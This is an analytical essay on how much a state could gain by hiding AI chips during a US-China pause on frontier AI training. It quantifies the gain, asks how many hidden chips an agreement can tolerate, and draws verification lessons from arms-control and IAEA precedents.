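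The gain is proportional to the length of the pause, but it depends much more weakly on the number of hidden chips. If inspectors found 90 per cent of the hidden chips, the gain would fall by 68 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, but only by 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. Cutting a three-year pause to six months would reduce the gain by 83 per cent in either case. This is the main reason to treat short and long pauses differently.

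The formula probably overestimates the hidden project's progress in most respects, because it assumes the same staff, data and contact with other researchers as a leading company and reduces only the compute. The project would also still have to train a new model to use its research gains in full. In six months, 40,000 H100s could complete about half of Grok 4's training run, and only if they ran no experiments. The state would mostly end the pause with better methods and a better-tuned copy of an old model, which it could then scale up on its declared chips. Its rival would restart its own chips the same day, perhaps two or three weeks behind in the case shown in the table's first row.

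### How much detection reduces the gain

If a programme faces a constant detection rate *h* and stops when somebody discovers it, its average running time over a pause of *T* years is:

(1 − exp(−hT)) ÷ h

Multiplying this by the project's speed gives the average gain. In the following table, the project has 1 per cent of frontier research compute and the elasticity is 0.5, so its speed is a tenth of the frontier's.

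| Detection rate per year | Average months gained in a 6-month pause | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 0.14 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Detection makes little difference over six months. At a detection rate of 0.14 per year, roughly the historical rate for secret weapons programmes, a hidden project has a 93 per cent chance of lasting the full period. Even a rate of 1 per year, which no inspectorate has shown it can reach, reduces the average gain by only about a fifth. The gain stays small because the state has few chips and little time. Over ten years, a rate of 0.5 per year reduces the average gain by 80 per cent, so a long agreement needs inspectors who can find hidden projects.

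The averages can mislead a government that worries about the worst case. At a rate of 0.14, a quarter of hidden projects would last the full ten years and gain all 12 months. A rival can't know in advance whether it faces one of these projects.

Detection also matters as a deterrent, because a government caught cheating would lose the agreement and perhaps face sanctions. A 7 per cent chance of discovery in six months probably wouldn't deter a determined government, but it would also have little reason to cheat for a gain of two or three weeks. A longer pause changes this calculation, because the possible gain and the chance of discovery both grow.

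### Comparison with the existing lead

Whether 0.6 months is a lot depends on how far apart the two sides were at the start. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Sacks has said the United States is six to nine months ahead.

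A gain of 0.6 months would close about a twelfth of a seven-month lead, and a gain of 3 months would close more than two fifths. The next table shows how long a pause would have to last for a hidden project that started seven months behind to catch up, if the other side made no progress.

| Share of research compute | Elasticity | To make up 7 months | To make up 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |
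| 1% | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

None of these times is under a year, though the bottom row comes close. A one-year pause would let that project recover six of the seven months.

The nine-month column allows for a weakness in the published measures. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months first, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. ChinaTalk estimates that this leaves out another two months of American lead. The measures also average over many tests, and the gap may be narrower in the skills that matter most. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where a model works through a software task by itself. This is also the most useful skill for automating AI research, so seven months may overstate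 the lead that a hidden research project would have to make up.

The measures also don't show how much China's position depends on following others. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven methods, and buy training data for less once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American developers, with roughly 16 times as much compute, should have a lead of about 13 months from that advantage alone. IFP estimates that distillation removes about half of this lead, and ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole removes somewhat more.

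A hidden project could learn from more advanced models only until it reached the paused frontier. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the lead that compute alone provides. If the 13 months for a 16-fold difference in compute are divided evenly among its four doublings, each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. A project with a hundredth of the frontier's compute and no outside help would then be about 22 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 11 months behind. Neither would reach the frontier on its own within six months. This calculation extrapolates far from a single data point, and it describes developers whose compute keeps growing. But it suggests that the gains in the first table are available only to a project that already has a frontier model or can get one.

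### Legal catching up

A developer that complies with the pause can also reduce the leader's advantage. If the pause forbids only systems more capable than today's best, a developer seven months behind can keep working until it reaches that level. It can use all of its declared chips and learn from existing models. At its normal pace, it would close about six months of the gap in six months, ten times what the hidden project in the first row gains.

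An American negotiator who wants to preserve a lead should therefore worry more about where the agreement sets the ceiling than about 40,000 missing chips. An agreement could instead freeze each developer at its current level, but the side that is behind would then have much less reason to sign.

Beijing also has reason to worry about hidden chips. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. If each country hid the same fraction of its compute, the United States would be hiding five times as much as China. With an elasticity of 0.5, an American hidden project would be about 2.2 times as fast as a Chinese one, and its gains would add to an existing American lead.

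### Chips hidden before the pause

The estimate already partly addresses the objection about chips set aside in advance, because it assumes that all of them are available on the first day. The gain still depends on how many there could be. An earlier illustration, based on uncertain smuggling and production figures, allowed for about 950,000 H100-equivalents missing from China's records, which would be 24 per cent of a leading developer's research compute. In six months, a project of that size would gain a substantial 2.9 months if the elasticity is 0.5, or 3.9 months if it is 0.3.

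But this project would have to switch the chips on. If they were H100s, they would draw more than 1,200 MW, more than Colossus 2, and even at the efficiency projected for Google's Omaha site they would need about 400 MW. In a short pause, power limits cheating more reliably than records do. A state might keep a million chips in storage, but it would struggle to use more than a fraction of them in secret. It could hold the rest in reserve for a longer agreement or in case the agreement collapsed.

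Diverting chips in declared data centres could add more computing power than the hidden sites do. Even the strong audits that Dean and Larsen propose might allow a state to divert 6 per cent of its declared chips. If the state with 30,000 hidden chips did this, it would have about 148,000 chips doing forbidden work, equivalent to 3.7 per cent of the leading developer's research compute. In six months, it would gain 1.2 months of progress with an elasticity of 0.5, or 2.2 months with 0.3.

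Those audits don't exist yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stay shut. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. A shutdown would largely solve diversion, because a large data centre that is supposed to be off shouldn't be drawing power or giving off heat. It would also cut off everyone who uses AI services, which governments might tolerate for a few weeks but probably not for a year.

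### A project close to a decisive threshold

An average month of progress may be harmless, but the last month before AI can take over AI research, or give its owner a military advantage nobody can counter, might not be. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in a November podcast interview that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). If he is right, some developer may already be close to such a threshold.

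The formula can also be used to ask how close a hidden project would have to be. To cross the threshold during a six-month pause, it would have to start within 0.6 months of it if it has 1 per cent of the compute and the elasticity is 0.5. With 10 per cent and 0.3, it would have to start within 3 months. For illustration, take Christiano's one in three and spread it evenly over twelve months of ordinary progress:

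| Situation during the six months | Ordinary progress made | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 months | 17% |
| Pause, hidden project with 1% of compute, elasticity 0.5 | 0.6 months | 1.7% |
| Pause, hidden project with 1% of compute, elasticity 0.3 | 1.5 months | 4% |
| Pause, hidden project with 10% of compute, elasticity 0.3 | 3 months | 8% |

Spreading the risk evenly over time is crude, because if AI is speeding up its own development, the first weeks probably carry less of the risk than the last ones. The table also assumes that the hidden project starts at the frontier, but a Chinese project seven months behind would have much further to go. Even so, a government that believed Christiano would find a 2 or 4 per cent risk alarming. The objection is a good reason not to call the remaining risk negligible, but it is a weak argument for rejecting the pause,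 since the risk without one is several times higher.

A state's incentive to cheat also depends on whether it believes a threshold is near. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies, short of compute and progressing more slowly, think the takeoff is still a long way off, and that Chinese policymakers seem to agree. A government with that view has little reason to risk a secret six-month dash. But it also has less reason to accept a pause, and its view could change quickly after one impressive American result.

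Theft could change the comparison more than hidden chips could. A state seven months behind that steals the leader's best model gains seven months at once, as much as the 1 per cent project would gain on its own in almost six years. Christiano argues that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a far more powerful system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the laboratories would no longer be able to slow down even if their models were going wrong. In lectures the same month, he argued for slowing down now, until developers have the security and risk management to slow down later, when it will matter more. A pause prevents developers from creating more dangerous models that could be stolen, though it does not protect existing ones.

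### Research that speeds itself up

The estimate holds the hidden project's speed constant, but automated research could make it grow. Suppose the speed starts at a tenth of the frontier's and doubles every *D* months. The gain over *T* months is then:

0.1 × (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

If the project's speed doubles every six months instead of staying constant, it gains 0.9 months rather than 0.6 in a six-month pause, 2.6 rather than 1.2 in a year, and 55 rather than 3.6 in three years. Compounding matters little over six months, but it makes the three-year estimate very unreliable.

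A small project probably wouldn't compound that quickly. If it needs ten times as long as a frontier developer to reach the same point, as in one version of Tadepalli's model, it can double its speed in six months only if the frontier developer would double its own in about 18 days. If the frontier developer's doubling time were six months, the hidden project's would be five years. The hidden project would then gain about 0.6 months of progress in six months and 4.5 months in three years.

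This reply depends on a theoretical penalty for small size that nobody has measured in an AI project. It is convincing for a six-month pause, where even the pessimistic version adds only about a week and a half. For longer pauses, the answer depends on a number that researchers don't know.

### Losing a lead by stopping

The political objection is usually to the leading country restraining itself. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Trump's view that the United States can't afford to lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to pace development but also thinks democracies must stay ahead of China. In the essay that Lifland answers, Amodei says stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

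This objection is strongest against a pause by one country alone. China's declared data centres would then continue at full speed, and it could gain up to six months during a six-month pause. Also hiding 30,000 chips would make no practical difference. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because a leader that slows down also gives its followers less to learn from. Suppose distillation and similar techniques save Chinese developers six months, and American developers hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose access to roughly six months of new models, so the balance may not change much. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead if compute is limited, but probably not all of it. These arguments about slowing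 down and delaying releases are weaker for a complete stop, because a follower seven months behind can still learn plenty from models that are already public.

In a mutual pause the leader loses much less from cheating, and how much depends on what the pause forbids. A state that ignores a restriction can't gain more than those who obey it lose. Lifland's modelling estimates that delaying a single pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. It also estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a new frontier model for AI research, would postpone full automation of that research by about two months. Hidden chips therefore can't do much to undermine the six-week delay, but that delay also achieves little, and a pause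 that achieves more gives states more reason to cheat.

### A short pause that keeps being extended

The favourable results in these estimates all depend on the pause ending. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed a letter calling for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* mentions that letter in an interview about a much longer halt, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, they would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run existing ones.

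Repeated renewals could turn a six-month pause into a long one without any government deciding on that. At each renewal, officials would see that a 1 per cent project would gain only 0.6 months from another six-month extension. After five renewals, the pause would have lasted three years and the project would have gained 3.6 months, or 9 months if the elasticity is 0.3. A state that expected renewals would also act differently from the start, perhaps by building more sites, recruiting more people, or storing chips until better methods made them more useful.

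Extensions also help inspectors, who after two years could have monitoring equipment that nobody had at the beginning. Before each renewal, governments could ask what inspectors had learned since the last one, and let the pause lapse if they had learned nothing. This only works if somebody pays for the equipment during the first six months, when the pause seems too short to need it.

The honest side's ability to restart matters as much as the cheat's gain. After a short pause, the honest side still has its chips, researchers and best models. If it discovers a hidden project in the fifth month, it can resume work within days or weeks, and the cheat keeps only a small head start. A ten-year halt in the production of training chips would gradually remove that option as the old chips wore out and the researchers found other jobs. By then, even 100,000 hidden chips might give a state a real strategic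 advantage, although they would be unimportant in a world that still had hundreds of millions.

### Too little time to build confidence

On the other hand, a short pause could be harder to trust than a long one, because inspectors would start with incomplete records and untested equipment, and the pause would end before they learned whether either was reliable. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) note that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and practical arrangements will require more research and testing.

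AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disagrees, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for declared laboratories and data centres, and these methods need little new technology. They don't help much with undeclared sites, where no inspectors are present.

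A clean record over six months would be weak evidence that no hidden site existed. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden programme. If inspectors find nothing, the chance falls as follows:

| Detection rate per year | After 6 months without a discovery | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 5% |

After six months, the government would believe almost exactly what it believed at the start. This doesn't refute the short-pause argument, which requires only that the hidden chips accomplish little, whether or not inspectors find them. But the government would have to accept the pause based on a calculation that depends on an elasticity and a hidden stock of chips, neither of which anyone has measured. A suspicious legislature may find such a calculation less persuasive than an inspector's report, even if the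 calculation is right.

At either detection rate in the table, inspectors would probably find no violations in the first six months even if there were a hidden programme. This lack of evidence becomes a more practical problem when the six months are up, because officials who want to extend the pause will be tempted to point out that inspectors have found no violations.

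## How large a gap an agreement can tolerate

No number of clean inspections can prove that a state has no hidden site, so a government that insists on certainty will never sign an agreement. A government that does sign has to choose how large a violation it needs to catch and how soon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute where Allan Krass wrote his 1985 book on verification, conceded in the book's preface that total certainty is unobtainable and asked instead what scale of evasion would matter militarily. It also observed that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

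### Two standards from arms control

American governments have usually asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988, when it was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, that detection should come early enough to deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the violation. This standard tolerates cheating too small to change the military balance.

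The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors work in each other's countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Even so, the United States learned only in 1990 that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. It found out when East Germany announced it was getting rid of its own (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, so it was debatable whether the Soviet Union had broken it, and the treaty stayed in force until 2019.

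People also disagree about which violations are significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that Soviet violations often mattered militarily and that nothing had deterred them, citing missile-tracking radars as one example. Others accepted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty on missile defences, but thought it would do little to help shoot down American missiles.

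The IAEA uses numbers instead. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made. This amount allows for manufacturing losses, so it is not the same as a critical mass. Each material also has a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA also sets a timeliness goal for detecting a diversion of each material. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

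| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

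The 2001 edition also gives the chance of success that inspectors aim for when they plan their sampling, which is 90 per cent at the high level and 20 per cent at the low level. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, to limit how many discrepancies they have to investigate.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the IAEA's thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. He also faults its one-month detection goal, because a state could make weapon parts from metal in 7 to 10 days and diplomats would need more than a month to stop it. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

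Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why the thresholds are hard to change. Halving the plutonium threshold to 4 kilograms, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is already short of money. The thresholds therefore reflect both how much material a bomb needs and how much inspection governments will pay for.

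### A matching standard for compute

For compute, the equivalent of a significant quantity is the smallest hidden cluster that could gain a stated lead within a stated time. Rearranging the earlier formula for months gained gives its size:

tolerated cluster = frontier research compute × (tolerated lead ÷ length of pause)^(1/*a*)

Here *a* is the research elasticity. A cluster of this size gains exactly the tolerated lead by the end of the pause if nobody finds it.

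Suppose the United States and China pause for six months, and each is willing to let the other gain a one-month lead. Assume again that a leading developer has 4 million H100-equivalents for research. If the elasticity is 0.5, the largest hidden cluster they can tolerate has (1/6)², or 1/36, of that compute, about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If the elasticity is 0.3, it has only about 10,000. The table repeats the calculation for longer agreements and for a tolerated lead of three months.

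| Length of agreement | One-month lead, *a* = 0.5 | One-month lead, *a* = 0.3 | Three-month lead, *a* = 0.5 | Three-month lead, *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 111,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 year | 28,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 39,000 |
| 3 years | 3,100 | 26 | 28,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 280 | Less than 1 | 2,500 | 18 |

Doubling the length of an agreement divides the size of the tolerated cluster by four if the elasticity is 0.5, and by ten if it is 0.3. In a longer agreement, the tolerated cluster can also be too small for satellites to detect. 111,000 H100s draw about 144 MW, which would be hard to hide at one site. The 3,100 H100s tolerated in a three-year agreement draw about 4 MW, well below what a state could probably hide.

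The smallest numbers in the table are not credible predictions, because nobody could do frontier research on 26 chips. The formula doesn't hold when the hidden share is that small. But if the elasticity is low, inspectors can't protect a long agreement just by finding chips, and the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips looks less extreme.

The calculation is cautious because it keeps the earlier assumption that the hidden project lacks only compute. The IAEA estimates conversion times with the same caution, assuming that a state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts.

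In a six-month pause with a tolerated lead of one month, the 30,000 chips missed in the earlier example are acceptable if the elasticity is 0.5. They are not acceptable if it is 0.3, because they would then give the state a lead of 1.4 months. If the state also diverts 6 per cent of its declared chips, it has 148,000 available, which is too many at either elasticity.

One month is an example, and the two governments might choose different figures. A country seven months ahead can tolerate losing a month of its lead. Its rival may tolerate less, because any secret gain by the leader would widen a gap that already worries it.

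The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the methods for counting and capping weapons were never designed for it. This is a good reason to distrust a chip limit that stays fixed for ten years, but a weaker objection to a short pause in frontier training, which still takes a great many chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes a middle position. It treats training compute as a defensible thing to monitor for now, because a large run is a visible industrial event, but not as a permanent measure of capability, because models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer, without further training.

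### How soon inspectors must find a larger cluster

A cluster above the tolerated size must be discovered early enough for governments to respond before it gains the tolerated lead. This illustration assumes a tolerated lead of one month, an elasticity of 0.5, and two months for governments to confirm the finding and act on it.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to gain one month | Latest useful discovery | Detection rate needed for a 90% chance |
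|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 3.2 months | 1.2 months | 24 per year |
| 40,000 | 10 months | 8 months | 3.5 per year |
| 10,000 | 20 months | 18 months | 1.5 per year |
| 1,000 | 5.3 years | 5.1 years | 0.45 per year |

These rates are all far above the 0.14 per year estimated from secret weapons programmes. Even the IAEA's low detection probability of 20 per cent would require a rate of about 0.33 per year for the cluster of 40,000 chips. But a pause that ends before the time in the second column avoids the problem, because the cluster can't gain a full month before everyone resumes work. A six-month pause therefore needs fast detection only for clusters above 111,000 chips, which are also the easiest to find.

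### Inspecting suspect sites

Satellite images or a tip can point to a suspicious building, but somebody has to go inside to confirm what it contains, so the agreement has to settle who may ask for a visit. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes two nuclear models that writers on AI often confuse. In one, an international agency, the IAEA, checks whether a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In the other, arms control between rivals, the parties agree on a protocol and each judges whether the other has complied.

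An agency may seem more impartial, but it relies on governments for money and for many of its leads. Governments that can demand visits themselves can act on intelligence they don't want to share, though they can also use visits to harass each other. Scher and colleagues lean towards letting governments demand visits. Their draft puts the agreement under an executive council that begins with only the United States and China. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance.

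Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the government that asked for it. The Foreign Service Journal points out that a sovereign state has to agree to every element of an inspection, and that a visit shows only one place at one time. A state could move its chips before inspectors arrived, but it would still have to explain an empty hall with a 13 MW power supply.

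Governments also have to agree on the number of visits. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. As Daley stresses, no technical expert had derived either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

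How much an extra visit helps depends on how good the leads are. Suppose intelligence agencies list 70 suspicious buildings, five of which contain hidden clusters, and inspectors choose at random. Three visits give them a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five, and seven visits give them 42 per cent. If the agencies could shorten the list to 20 buildings without losing any of the five, three visits would give a 60 per cent chance. In this example, better intelligence would improve the chance of detection more than the four extra visits that Washington and Moscow disagreed over.

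Inspecting an innocent site uses up part of the inspection quota and needlessly exposes the owner's secrets. A false accusation can do more damage. Suppose inspectors carry out 40 independent tests a year on a state that has hidden nothing, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent. If inspectors repeat each test independently and accuse the state only when both results are positive, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. But if each test detects 90 per cent of violations, requiring two positive results lowers the detection rate to 81 per cent. The parties should agree on a rule before anyone raises an alarm, because afterwards each will argue for the rule that suits it.

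### Better monitoring exposes more secrets

Daley argues in War on the Rocks (August 2026) that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. To check a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The same information shows how fast the state could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Software that is good at finding violations in these data is also good at finding secrets, and a rival can store the data and analyse them years later with better software.

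A state that fears this will share less. Its rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which would expose even more. Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle by improving both analysis and evasion.

Daley draws partly on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters somewhere between the two, because they are large and visible but the same chips can do commercial and military work.

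Even satellites caused disputes of this kind. SIPRI notes that several arms treaties forbade interference with the other side's national technical means of verification, but states could still block intelligence gathering on unrelated matters. The boundary between verification and other intelligence gathering was very sensitive.

States have nevertheless accepted this kind of exposure before. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The two countries also started with less sensitive weapons, allowing inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. However, Baker's optimism depends on inspection methods that protect secrets, and many of these are not ready. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper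 limits could leak sensitive information and concentrate power.

Daley's argument is more convincing for declared data centres than for suspect sites. At a suspect site, inspectors only need to find out whether the building contains a large number of AI chips, which they can do without learning what the chips compute. The owner could cover unrelated equipment before letting them in. But some suspect sites will turn out to be military or intelligence facilities, where even a short visit reveals something valuable.

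Daley's remedy is filterability, his term for a monitoring system that separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants experts from both sides to test claims about evasion together, so that opponents can't treat every hypothetical trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. An AI pause would need results much faster, so Daley proposes short cycles of tests that could begin unofficially.

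Panda worries more about how governments react to the uncertainty that remains. He advises them to avoid worst-case thinking, because uncertainty about a rival can lead them to take expensive precautions. He also notes that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

### Limiting the harm of chips that nobody finds

Some chips may stay hidden however good the inspections are, so governments also need to limit what those chips can accomplish. Securing model weights is most urgent, because a single theft could shrink the leader's lead by far more than the tolerated month. Better security slows research, because fewer people can handle the weights and every transfer needs checking. It also prevents developers from publishing their best models. Supporters of open models object to this because they think published weights spread power more widely and let outsiders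 look for flaws. Even with better security, governments can't recall weights that are already public.

Governments can also limit the spread of AI methods. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on AI research modeled on the ones that states already have for nuclear and chemical weapons, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scientists would lose freedom to publish, and some safety research would become harder because it relies on the same methods. Plan A expects the methods to leak anyway, so it disputes this approach.

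A reserve that can resume work quickly protects the honest side if the agreement collapses. A state caught cheating might switch all its declared chips to forbidden work the same day. If the honest side then needed two months to restart, it would fall behind by about two months. A hidden project with 1 per cent of the compute would gain less than a third of that in a six-month pause, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. To restart quickly, the honest side needs working chips, current code and researchers who have not left for other jobs. The chips can serve customers during the pause, but keeping a frontier research team together is expensive, and a rival may see it as preparation to break the agreement.

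Not everyone wants such a reserve, and the proposed ten-year halt in making training chips would gradually eliminate it. Fist and colleagues instead recommend, as insurance, a longer American lead over China and technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI. A longer lead would give the United States more room for error but would make China less likely to sign an agreement.

The parties also need to agree in advance how to respond to a discovery. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and allow escalation to direct disruption of the forbidden work. If discovery is unlikely, the penalty has to be severe to deter cheating. If the chance of discovery in six months is 7 per cent, as the historical rate implies, the penalty would have to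 be about 14 times the gain to deter a government that simply compared expected gains and losses.

A false alarm could destroy an agreement with automatic penalties, but if penalties are optional, governments can ignore violations that are inconvenient to punish. Directly disrupting a violation could start a war. The Heritage Foundation thought American officials had put too much faith in a joint commission that heard complaints about Soviet violations. Baker and colleagues worry that enforcement powers could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

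### A procedure for judging a proposed pause

A legislator or official can test a proposal in five steps:

1. Ask its supporters for the tolerated lead, the maximum length including renewals, and each side's frontier research compute. They should also estimate the hidden stock, diverted use, the detection rate, and the time needed to respond and to restart, with a range for each.
2. Calculate the tolerated cluster with elasticities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for the stated length and for three times that length. For a six-month pause and a one-month lead, the first calculation gives 10,000, 111,000 and 309,000 H100-equivalents.
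3. Compare these figures with the forbidden work a state could do if inspectors missed 1.5, 5 or 15 per cent of its chips and it also diverted 6 per cent of the declared ones. Leave out hidden chips that it could not power in secret.
4. For any cluster above the tolerated size, check whether inspectors could find it early enough for governments to respond. Test detection rates from 0.1 to 0.5 per year, and use a higher one only if somebody can show how inspectors would achieve it.
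5. Repeat the comparison for the most likely alternative, which may be no agreement at all.

The proposal fails its own standard if a plausible cluster exceeds the tolerated lead at an elasticity of 0.5 and inspectors are unlikely to find it in time. If it fails only at 0.3, the parties could shorten the pause or check power supplies more strictly. It should also count against the proposal if the restart time is longer than the tolerated lead, if the pause is renewed without a fresh estimate, or if the parties have not agreed how to respond to a violation. The possibility of an undiscovered site should not count against it, because every agreement has that weakness. A pause that misses the standard by a few weeks may still be better than none, since an unrestrained rival would make a full six months of progress in six months.
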